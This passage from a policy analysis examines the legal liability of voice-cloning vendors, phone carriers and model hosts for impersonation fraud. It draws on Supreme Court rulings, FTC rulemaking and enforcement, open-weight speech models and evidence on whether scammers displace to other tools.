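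On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that decision. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* sets out the new test, under which a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this in two ways:

- The provider actively encouraged the infringement.
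- The provider sold a service tailored to infringement.

Thomas, again writing for the Court, said that "mere knowledge that a service will be used to infringe is insufficient." Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* reports that a service counts as tailored to infringement if it has no real commercial use beyond piracy. Internet access has many other commercial uses. Cox had also banned piracy in its contracts, sent warnings and suspended some accounts.

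All nine justices sided with Cox, but only seven joined Thomas's opinion. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have kept other routes to secondary liability open, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). The difference matters because lower courts had for decades held suppliers liable based on knowledge, and Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) concludes that the ruling upends those decisions. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Should’ve Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* warns that the rule may be simple to state and hard to apply. For instance, it is unclear how a court should treat a general service with one feature that customers use almost entirely for something illegal.

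### What the two rulings mean for AI firms

*Taamneh* interpreted a terrorism statute and *Cox* interpreted copyright law. Neither prevents a state from making a voice cloning vendor liable for negligence, or Congress from writing a stricter law. But both draw on general principles of secondary liability, so a vendor sued over a customer's fraud would cite them.

How lower courts will apply *Cox* to AI is still largely unsettled. In April 2025 a federal judge in New York let newspapers proceed with a claim that OpenAI had contributed to copyright infringement by ChatGPT's users. He relied on allegations that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that users would get infringing text. That reasoning would be hard to repeat after *Cox*, because a newspaper would now need to show that the company encouraged infringement or tailored its product to it. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In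 ISP Copyright Liability* also says the decision could affect generative AI services.

AI companies can't fully rely on the two rulings, because their models do more than carry what customers send. Cox supplied a connection, and Twitter displayed posts that other people had written. A voice cloning vendor makes the fake recording itself, which is more substantial help. Under *Taamneh*, that might make up for knowing less about the customer's plan, though the vendor would still need to know something about it. No court appears to have applied either ruling to a fraud victim's claim against a voice cloning vendor.

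### The FTC's clause on supplying the means of fraud

The FTC came closest to setting a fault standard for such vendors when it wrote its Impersonation Rule. In October 2022 it proposed a ban on impersonating businesses and government agencies. A separate clause would have banned providing the "means and instrumentalities" for such impersonation. Under an old idea in FTC law, a company that gives someone else the means to deceive the public also commits deception.

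The clause did not mention knowledge, so read literally, it could have covered a company that sold a scammer an ordinary email account. More than 20 commenters discussed it, and most liked the idea but wanted limits. William MacLeod, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told a hearing that "people unaware of a fraud should not face massive liability for it."

Industry groups disagreed about how much a supplier should have to know. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) records their proposals, which cover most of the scale:

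| Group | Whom it represents | What it wanted the FTC to prove |
|---|---|---|
| USTelecom | Broadband companies | Knowledge, or reason to expect the misuse |
| Consumer Technology Association | Consumer technology companies | Knowledge or conscious avoidance |
| NCTA | Cable companies | Actual knowledge, and that the thing supplied was itself deceptive |
| M3AAWG | An industry group working against online abuse | Willfulness or bad faith, with clear intent and specific knowledge |

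The FTC left the clause out of the final rule, which it published on March 1, 2024. The agency said the clause needed further analysis and that it knew of no other rule that identified a violation of this kind.

On the same day, the FTC proposed a new version in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made it unlawful to provide goods or services "with knowledge or reason to know" that someone would use them for unlawful impersonation. It asked whether this should apply to AI platforms that create images, video or text. It also proposed to ban the impersonation of individuals, real or fictitious, which would have covered the fake grandson. The agency was receiving thousands to tens of thousands of complaints each quarter about romance scams and people posing as friends or relatives. The quarterly median reported loss in the friend-or-relative scams ranged from $614 to $800, far less than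 the families in New Hampshire lost.

The FTC did not copy the milder wording of the Telemarketing Sales Rule, explaining that Congress had specifically authorized liability for assisting telemarketing fraud. The general FTC Act has no such language. The agency therefore relied on older cases in which the supplier itself had deceived people by passing on a false claim it had reason to expect would mislead them.

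The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, objected to that legal basis because the FTC's evidence contained no example of a supplier passing on a false statement. The objection is serious for voice tools. ElevenLabs did not tell Carpenter anything false when it gave him the fake Biden recording, since he had asked for a fake. The false statement came later, when the calls presented the recording to voters as real.

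A rule would have mattered mainly because it would have helped the FTC recover money. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's quickest way of recovering victims' losses in court, but the agency can still sue directly for refunds and civil penalties when a company breaks a specific rule. To win penalties, it must show that the company knew its conduct was unlawful or that the circumstances made this clear. So even the first version of the clause would have given unwitting suppliers some protection from penalties, though not from having to fund refunds.

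Technology investors and trade groups opposed the new version too. The FTC had said this version would impose no compliance costs, but TechNet and other groups replied that "reason to know" would in practice require suppliers to watch for misuse, which would cost money and discourage useful products. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supported the ban on impersonating individuals but objected to holding suppliers liable for what they ought to have realized.

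On December 26, 2024, the FTC announced in another notice (Federal Register, 2024) that it would not proceed with the supplier clause "at this time." It held a hearing on the impersonation of individuals on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. Neither part of the proposal appears to have become a final rule by early December 2026.

The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda*, published in August 2026, still lists the Impersonation Rule as a current rulemaking but describes no planned change. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026), the agency says it prefers enforcing existing law to writing new rules. In September, it requested comments on advertising platforms. According to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), the FTC thinks these platforms profit from optimizing ads "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate."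 It has not proposed specific wording, as Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026) notes, so the fault standard for platforms is also undecided.

### Rytr's AI-written reviews

Without a supplier clause, the FTC can still bring individual cases, but it now does so in fewer circumstances. In September 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of providing the means of deception by offering a tool that wrote customer reviews. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and the FTC barred it for 20 years from selling a review-writing tool, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

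In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC canceled the settlement. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners wrote that courts and the agency had recognized the theory in at least three situations:

1. A supplier gives a seller deceptive marketing material, and the seller uses it on consumers.
2. A supplier provides something inherently deceptive.
3. A supplier knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to break the law.

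They found that Rytr fitted none of them. Its tool could help an honest customer draft a review, and the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew the reviews were deceptive, or even that anyone had posted them. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same case could be made against makers of pencils, paper and smartphones.

The pencil comparison is fair to a vendor that has no sign of misuse, but much less fair once victims complain. This is because an online vendor has an account, a payment record and often the text of every request, while a pencil maker cannot look up who bought a particular pencil or stop it from writing. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* reads the order as largely rejecting liability for neutral tools, but notes that a business with reason to know of the unlawful use can still be liable.

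The order could also affect the Consumer Federation of America's complaint accusing Speechify of unfair practices, because the federation's own testers made the fake clips in the complaint. In Rytr's case, the FTC wanted evidence of likely injury to consumers, weighed against the tool's benefits. It would probably also want evidence that Speechify clones had harmed real people.

### The "Active Listening" cases

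The FTC used the theory again in May 2026 against two small marketing firms that had worked with CMG Media Corporation. CMG sold other businesses an advertising service called "Active Listening," which supposedly used AI to pick up relevant conversations through smart devices and target ads at the people speaking. The FTC alleges that no such tool existed and that the companies bought email lists and resold them at a large markup.

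DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) describes the count against the two smaller firms, which allegedly gave CMG the misleading marketing material. The three companies agreed to pay $930,000 in total. DLA Piper believes this is the first such count since the FTC canceled the Rytr settlement and considers it a traditional use of the theory.

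These firms allegedly supplied the false claims themselves, and CMG only had to repeat them to its customers. A voice cloning vendor, by contrast, supplies a capability, and its customer decides whom to imitate and what to say. To hold the vendor liable, the FTC would have to rely on the part of the theory that depends on what the vendor knew. The case therefore offers little guidance on how many warnings would be enough to make a vendor liable.

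### One vendor, before and after complaints

Suppose a vendor lets customers clone any voice by ticking a box. One customer clones the voices of strangers' children and calls their parents to ask for money. After each call the victim sends the vendor a recording with the date and time, which is enough for staff to find the account. The vendor does nothing. Assume also that the law covers lost money, which, as the earlier discussion of products liability showed, it often doesn't. Whether the vendor is liable to the next victim depends on the standard and on the number of complaints so far:

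| Standard | Before any complaint | After one specific complaint | After fifty complaints about the same account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Yes, if the missing consent check is a defect | The same | The same |
| Negligence or "reason to know" | Only if selling without a consent check was careless | Probably, since a careful vendor would have checked the account | Yes |
| Knowledge or conscious avoidance | No | Only if staff believed the complaint or deliberately avoided checking it | Almost certainly |
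| Actual knowledge after notice | No | Yes, if the recording makes the fraud clear | Yes |
| Intent | No | No | Not under *Cox*, but possibly under *Taamneh* |

Before any complaint, liability depends almost entirely on the product's design. A victim can win only by showing that the vendor should have had a consent check, and what anyone at the company knew is irrelevant.

The standards differ most after one complaint, when a notice rule can be stricter than the Telemarketing Sales Rule, although it is usually considered milder. Under a notice rule, a clear complaint triggers the duty to act even if an overworked employee misfiled it. The Telemarketing Sales Rule's conscious avoidance standard requires something closer to a decision not to find out, and misfiling one email doesn't show that.

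After fifty complaints, only the intent standard still protects the vendor. Under the reasoning in *Cox*, the vendor would have a good defense if it never promoted its tool for fraud and most customers used it lawfully. The complaints would prove that the vendor knew about the fraud, but *Cox* held that knowledge alone is not enough. *Taamneh* might lead to a different result because the complaints concern one customer and one continuing crime, which would make the vendor less like Twitter and more like the company that kept mailing morphine to the same doctor.

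The amounts at stake also depend on how the scammer behaves. Suppose there are 51 victims, each of whom loses $10,000 and complains before the next call. The vendor would owe the following:

| Standard | If the scammer uses one account | If the scammer opens a new account for each victim |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, if the missing consent check is a defect | $510,000 | $510,000 |
| Negligence, if selling without a consent check was careless | $510,000 | $510,000 |
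| Negligence, if only ignoring the complaints was careless | $500,000 | $0 |
| Conscious avoidance, if it began with the fifth complaint | $460,000 | $0 |
| Actual knowledge after the first complaint | $500,000 | $0 |
| Intent, as in *Cox* | $0 | $0 |

If the scammer uses one account, the choice between the middle standards changes the vendor's liability by only $40,000, while requiring intent eliminates it. If the scammer opens a new account for each victim, he has already abandoned each account by the time a complaint about it arrives. Standards based on knowledge of a particular customer then don't help victims, unless the complaints together reveal a pattern that the vendor should have recognized. The vendor has a financial reason to make cloning strangers' voices harder only if it can be held liable for the design itself.

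### Why industry wants liability for conduct

BSA argues that a company should be liable for what it does rather than for how things turn out. If two vendors had identical safeguards and a skilled scammer happened to choose one of them, strict liability would make only that vendor pay. BSA prefers a duty of care combined with a list of steps a company can take to meet it. It cites Colorado's AI law, which gave companies that took certain steps a legal presumption that they had been careful.

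With a list of this kind, a firm knows in advance what to spend. The case against strict liability is strongest for harms a supplier can hardly influence, such as fraud by a scammer who gets past a good consent check with a clone made elsewhere. It is weaker when the supplier chose the risky design and earns money from it, because strict liability would make the product's price reflect the harm.

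BSA's argument does not support the milder standards that other trade groups asked the FTC for. A duty of care is a negligence standard, so a vendor can breach it without knowing about any particular fraud. BSA says that companies should identify risks and act promptly when problems emerge. A vendor that ignored the first specific complaint would fail that test, and a vendor with no way to receive complaints might fail it before anyone tried to complain.

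Suppliers have a better case for a knowledge requirement when the evidence is ambiguous. Rytr could see that some users had generated thousands of reviews, but an agency with many clients might do that honestly. After a fraud comes to light, a judge or regulator may find the warning signs more obvious than they were at the time. A vendor that fears this will close accounts on weak evidence, and an audiobook producer could lose access because of one complaint from a rival. Requiring specific evidence about a specific customer before the supplier is liable reduces that risk.

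### Whether a knowledge test rewards not looking

Critics of knowledge tests reply that a company can control what it knows. Suppose that 50 of a vendor's accounts are fraudulent and each will take another $10,000 from victims. A review team costing $100,000 a year would find all 50 and close 45 of them in time, but act too late on the other five. Assume the vendor is liable for those late cases under both of these standards:

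| Standard | Vendor's cost with the team | Vendor's cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | $150,000 | $0 |
| Negligence | $150,000 | $500,000 |

The team prevents $450,000 in losses, so it is well worth having. But under an actual-knowledge standard, the vendor saves $150,000 by not hiring it, because a vendor that never learns which accounts are fraudulent owes nothing. If it hires the team, it has to pay for its five mistakes. California's 96-hour deadline for revoking licenses creates a similar incentive not to look.

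The law usually treats conscious avoidance as knowledge, but this solves only part of the problem. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court said that willful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A manager who tells staff to stop opening fraud complaints would probably meet both conditions. A start-up that never set up a complaints address might meet neither, even though it knows just as little about its customers.

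An intent standard does not penalize a vendor for looking for misuse. Cox could read all its notices without becoming liable for what they contained, and a voice vendor could do the same. But the vendor would have no legal reason to hire the team or to close the accounts it found. It would save $100,000 by doing nothing, and the victims would still lose $500,000.

Lawmakers could keep a notice requirement but make deliberate ignorance harder. They could require vendors to provide a working address for complaints, as the Digital Services Act requires of hosts, and treat a vendor as knowing about a complaint when it arrives rather than when someone reads it. They could also protect a vendor from liability for what its own searches find if it acts within a fixed time. In the example, this would remove the extra $50,000 that the vendor risks by looking. The vendor would still have to spend $100,000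 on the team, so the law would also need to require reasonable review or treat the lack of it as evidence of negligence.

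## Whether duties work when tools and callers are out of reach

A duty works only on firms that obey it or that a regulator can punish. If a vendor refuses to clone a stranger's voice, a scammer can download a free model. A call center can operate from a country where American regulators have no power, and the owner of a carrier the FCC has removed can register another. Criminologists call such shifts displacement, which is often only partial, but critics of supplier duties conclude that the rules only move misuse elsewhere and leave honest firms with the cost.

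### Telling displacement from success

Suppose a vendor's consent check cuts the frauds committed with its clones from 1,000 a year to 200, but 600 of the 800 blocked frauds are then committed with other tools. The vendor's records would show an 80% reduction, but the check would spare only 200 people a year from losing money.

Nobody can observe every fraud, so researchers would need several measures:

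| Measure | If the duty prevents misuse | If misuse only moves |
|---|---|---|
| Total volume, across all tools and carriers | Falls and stays down | Falls at the regulated firm and rises elsewhere |
| Price of the illicit service | Rises, because fewer suppliers offer it | Stays about the same |
| Skill needed | Rises, so casual users give up | Stays low |
| Time to resume | Months, or never | Hours or days |

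The price is informative only alongside the volume. A shortage of suppliers should push the price up, so if price and volume both fall, demand has probably dropped for some other reason.

### Voice models that run at home

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) lists a dozen families of open-weight speech models, the newest released in June 2026. Several of them can clone voices, including Chatterbox, from Resemble AI. Resemble AI was the only vendor in the Consumer Reports test that took steps toward checking both identity and consent, but someone who downloads Chatterbox can skip both checks.

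These models can run without a data center. A version of Qwen3-TTS, another model on the list, has 1.7 billion parameters, which take up 3.4 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on the graphics card of an ordinary gaming computer. The security company NCC Group, quoted by the Joint Economic Committee, found in September 2025 that real-time cloning was within reach of people with "even limited technical and financial means."

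The gap between free and commercial models is harder to judge. *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (2026) compares FlashLabs' downloadable model with ElevenLabs. Listeners found ElevenLabs more natural by 57.2% to 24.4%, but the two were almost level on resemblance to the speaker, at 42.4% to 40.6%, with the rest ties. In another comparison, listeners preferred ElevenLabs to a recording of the real speaker 46 times out of 50. Listeners evidently favor polish, which matters less to a scammer than resemblance.

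Mistral, a French AI company, reported a more impressive result in *Voxtral TTS* (2026). In blind tests, native speakers preferred its voice clones to those of ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 model 68.4% of the time. That result applies to the version Mistral sells. Mistral also released the model's weights, but the download can't clone a voice. According to *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, vLLM's guide to running the model, the public files omit the encoder, which converts a recording into a form the model can imitate.

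ElevenLabs had also reached version 4 by October 2026. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) compared that version with other commercial systems, and one of HeyGen's own cloning methods won 63% of the votes on resemblance against version 4. No published test seems to compare version 4 with a model that people can download and use for cloning.

*Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) tested several free models on 674 samples and found that Qwen3-TTS and IndexTTS2 spoke very clearly but in a studio-like voice that drifted from the real speaker's. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) rates open models more highly, saying they have brought state-of-the-art quality to people's own computers. Even if a gap remains, the free models are probably good enough for many scams, because a telephone line removes much of the detail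 in a voice and a frightened parent is not comparing two clips side by side.

### Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice

On August 25, 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, which can generate 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers. Eleven days later it announced that it had removed the code. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) explains that the company had discovered uses "inconsistent with the stated intent," but does not describe them.

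By then, other people had copies. According to a programmer's page on PyPI (2025), a library of Python software, Microsoft deleted the largest model on September 4. The page offers a backup of the code and the models. A copy of the largest model was still on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, in August 2026. Anyone who had saved the files could keep using the model without interruption. Microsoft also continued to link to the weights of a smaller version.

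The people who reposted the model apparently had the right to do so, since Microsoft had released it under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy and redistribute it. Hugging Face would therefore have needed a reason other than the license to remove the copies.

According to Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models*, one collection of copies, Microsoft's safeguards are "baked into the released weights." The listed safeguards are a spoken disclaimer, a watermark and a log of requests. The claim about the log can't be right, because a file of weights cannot record what someone does on their own computer. If the accompanying code adds the watermark, the user can also easily remove it by deleting that step.

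Some developers now withhold the riskiest part from the start. For a later model, Microsoft (2025) supplied a fixed set of voices "to mitigate deepfake risks" and told users who wanted a different voice to contact the company. Mistral's missing encoder has a similar effect, though the motive may be partly commercial, since custom voices are available through Mistral's paid platform, according to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*. *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026) reports that CosyVoice 3's developers released the 0.5-billion-parameter version but not the 1.5-billion one. A smaller model may still clone well, so withholding the larger model is a less certain safeguard than withholding the encoder.

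### Duties on releasing and hosting weights

Since a developer cannot recall a released model, a duty on open-weight developers has to apply before release. The law could require them to test whether a model clones strangers' voices and, if it does, to leave out the encoder or offer it only to users they have checked. Someone with enough skill and computing power might train a replacement, but most casual users could not. These limits would burden people with good reasons to clone a voice privately, such as a patient who does not want to send recordings to a company.

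A site that hosts models could have a duty to remove withdrawn ones when notified. It could compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that is identical for exact copies, and block matching uploads. Changing a single parameter changes the hash, so this would stop only people who upload the file unaltered. But the copy of VibeVoice on Hugging Face is hardly disguised. Its page thanks the user it was duplicated from, and a search by name would have found it.

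Such a duty would have to cover every large host to work. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people, under pressure from payment companies. In July, 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face, so they were available again within two months. 404 Media did not measure whether people used the models less after they moved to Hugging Face, so the ban's total effect on misuse is unknown.

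### Callers and call centers abroad

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told a Senate committee in April 2026 that many scam call centers operate overseas, "where they don't bat an eye" at the agency's civil lawsuits. CyberScoop's *The FTC's AI portfolio is about to get bigger* (2026) adds that the FTC was open to new powers from Congress. New penalties would not help much against callers American courts can't reach.

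The call still has to enter the American network. The gateway provider, the company that first receives the call from a foreign carrier, is in the United States and subject to the FCC. The existing duty to know upstream carriers applies whether they are "foreign or domestic," in the FCC's words. The stricter checks proposed in May 2026 would presumably require a gateway provider to find out who owns a foreign carrier and whether another company has dropped it. The gateway provider may have trouble verifying documents from a foreign business register, but it can decline to contract with the carrier.

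In October 2025 the FCC proposed that carriers tell people when a call comes from abroad, and asked whether to ban the spoofing of American numbers on such calls. A label would help if a scammer abroad told a mother that her son was in jail two towns away, but it would help less if the scammer said her son had been arrested on holiday in Mexico.

Foreign callers can also make their calls look domestic with a SIM box, which holds many SIM cards and turns internet calls from anywhere into local mobile calls. In September 2025 the Secret Service announced that it had seized more than 300 such servers and 100,000 SIM cards around New York. SIM box calls don't pass through a gateway, so the mobile carrier that issued the cards would have to notice the calling pattern.

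The FCC's November 2026 ban on direct access to American phone numbers covers China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, among others, according to *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Fox Business, 2026). It also restricts internet-based carriers that use Huawei or ZTE equipment, according to *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access* (KFBK News Radio, 2026), which describes preventing espionage as a second aim. The FCC is considering revoking the existing authorizations of companies it sees as security risks.

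The ban follows orders in December 2025 that required affiliates of the same three companies to correct their filings in the carrier database, as Rupy (2025) describes in *FCC First National Security Cited for Removal From Robocall Mitigation Database*. The FCC does not appear to have published how many scam calls used numbers that these firms obtained directly, so the ban's likely effect on fraud is hard to estimate. A scammer can still rent a number from an American company under a false name, as the person who impersonated the FCC did at Telnyx, so the ban may do more for national security than for the victims of phone scams.

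### Carriers that return under new names

John Spiller, the robocaller who started at least four companies after a court barred him from the business, shows how little a removal can cost the person behind a carrier. On November 9, 2026, a coalition of 49 attorneys general sent the FCC suggestions for making a return harder. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) lists them. The ones most relevant to returning carriers are:

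- The FCC should check a carrier's information before listing it, rather than afterward.
- Carriers should disclose related companies and prove any claim to be based in the United States.
- Carriers should provide evidence that they are solvent.
- The FCC should publish the past filings of carriers it has removed.
- Carriers should certify that their filings are truthful and that they will answer traceback requests within 24 hours, so that the FCC can remove them faster if they don't.

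Publishing old filings would be cheap and useful, because a carrier could compare a new customer's address, owners and telephone numbers with those of removed companies. The comparison would work less well if the new owner on paper were someone's stepfather, as in Spiller's case. The requirement to disclose related companies is meant to address that problem, but a person willing to use a false owner may also lie about related companies.

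A simple calculation shows which barriers matter most. Take an operator whose carrier earns $10,000 a week from scam calls and lasts ten weeks before the FCC removes it. Setting up a replacement costs $5,000, so each company makes a profit of $95,000:

| Barrier to returning | Weeks from one launch to the next | Profit per company | Average profit per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none, back within a week | 11 | $95,000 | About $8,600 |
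| Eight weeks of checks | 18 | $95,000 | About $5,300 |
| Back within a week, but forfeits a $100,000 bond on removal | 11 | −$5,000 | A loss |

Checks that take eight weeks cut the operator's income by less than half, and they don't cut it at all if he registers a spare company in advance. A bond eliminates his profit. The attorneys general asked only for evidence of solvency, which is weaker because the carrier can withdraw the money the day after it files. But a bond would also burden small, honest carriers.

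Another of their suggestions could backfire. They want carriers that the FCC has ordered removed to warn customers that their calls will be blocked. The warning is fair to a dental practice that needs a new supplier, but it gives a scammer the same notice.

Slow enforcement also does little to deter an operator who can return in a week. The attorneys general's task force sent warning letters to 37 carriers in 2025, and in late October 2026 the FCC ordered six of them to fix their problems. In September, attorneys general also asked the FCC to make carriers vet the companies they do business with (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies*). The first check would then fall to a carrier, which can act within a day.

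### Before-and-after evidence

The best-known result from cutting off carriers concerns calls about car warranties. One group made more than five billion robocalls in three months of 2021. In July 2022 the FCC told American carriers to stop accepting the group's traffic, and it later said that car warranty calls had fallen by 99%. This before-and-after count has no comparison group, but a drop that large is unlikely to be chance.

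Total robocalls did not fall when the warranty calls did. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimated that Americans received about 50.5 billion robocalls in 2021, 50.3 billion in 2022 and 55 billion in 2023. If the warranty calls were still a large share of the total when the FCC acted, other calls must have replaced them. Those could have been new scams or lawful calls, since YouMail's totals include both. The order clearly stopped one campaign, but these totals don't show whether it reduced fraud.

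The FCC does not seem to have published even a count of this kind for the more than 1,400 removals since January 2025. A useful study would track illegal calls made by each removed carrier's former customers.

The evidence on image-abuse sites is no better. The 16 sites that San Francisco sued had about 33 million visits a month in the first half of 2024. In July 2025, the publication Indicator estimated that 85 such sites had averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. These figures can't show whether traffic fell, because the first counts visits and the second counts visitors, who may each visit many times, and the two lists contain different sites. Neither figure shows what happened to the customers of the ten sites that went offline or became unavailable in California.

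*Assessing the Aftermath* (Anh Vu and colleagues, 2025) is a better-designed study of a different illegal market, websites that sell attacks to knock other websites offline. It measured web traffic and attacks before and after police seized dozens of these sites in December 2022. More than half were back under new addresses, typically within a day, so the operation failed by the time-to-resume measure. But the returning sites had lost 80% to 90% of their visitors, and attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%. The effect lasted about six weeks at most, and a second round of seizures in 2023 did little.

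These results suggest that a service can return quickly without regaining all its customers, and that one round of removals is not enough. They probably apply better to nudify sites, whose casual users have to find the new address, than to scam carriers, which can message it to their few large customers.

Britain's bank refund scheme provides a rough estimate of how much fraud moves elsewhere. If displaced scammers caused the whole rise in international transfer scams, losses equal to about 53% of the reduction under the scheme moved to that route.

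### How displacement changes who should act

The earlier model of a vendor check and a carrier check assumed that blocked scammers gave up. The vendor's check cost $2 million and stopped 60% of $10 million in losses, while the carrier's cost $3 million and stopped 50%. Now suppose that some of the scammers the vendor blocks switch to a free model and call anyway. The carrier's check still applies to them, because it does not depend on how they made the voice:

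| Blocked scams that return with a free tool | Total cost, vendor check only | Total cost, carrier check only | Total cost, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 million | $8 million | $7 million |
| One-third | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Two-thirds | $10 million | $8 million | $9 million |
| All | $12 million | $8 million | $10 million |

The vendor is the least-cost avoider only if fewer than a third of the scams it blocks return. If two-thirds return, the total cost with its check is $10 million, the same as doing nothing. But some of the calls that carriers block may also get through another way, such as a new carrier or WhatsApp. If a fifth do, the total cost with only the carrier check is $9 million, and the vendor's check is cheaper as long as fewer than half of the scams it blocks return.

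Displacement therefore weakens the case for relying mainly on vendors to stop organized fraud, because fraud groups can run a free model instead. It matters less for teenagers and other casual users, who may give up at the first obstacle. A vendor's records also still help trace people who keep using its service. For open-weight developers, the argument supports a duty before release but gives little reason for one afterward.

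Resellers are the easiest firms to replace, so a duty on them needs backing from the company that supplies them. Platforms are more like carriers, since a social network can remove a fake image whichever model made it, though the image may reappear on a site that ignores removal requests. Banks can stop a payment whatever tool or telephone company the scammer used, unless the victim pays in cash or cryptocurrency.

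Displacement, where scammers switch to tools or places the rules don't reach, is a fair argument against costly rules for vendors, but it also weakens the case for holding only the wrongdoer liable. Callers abroad escape punishment even more easily than they escape a carrier's checks, and a scammer who runs a free model at home leaves no vendor records for investigators to follow.
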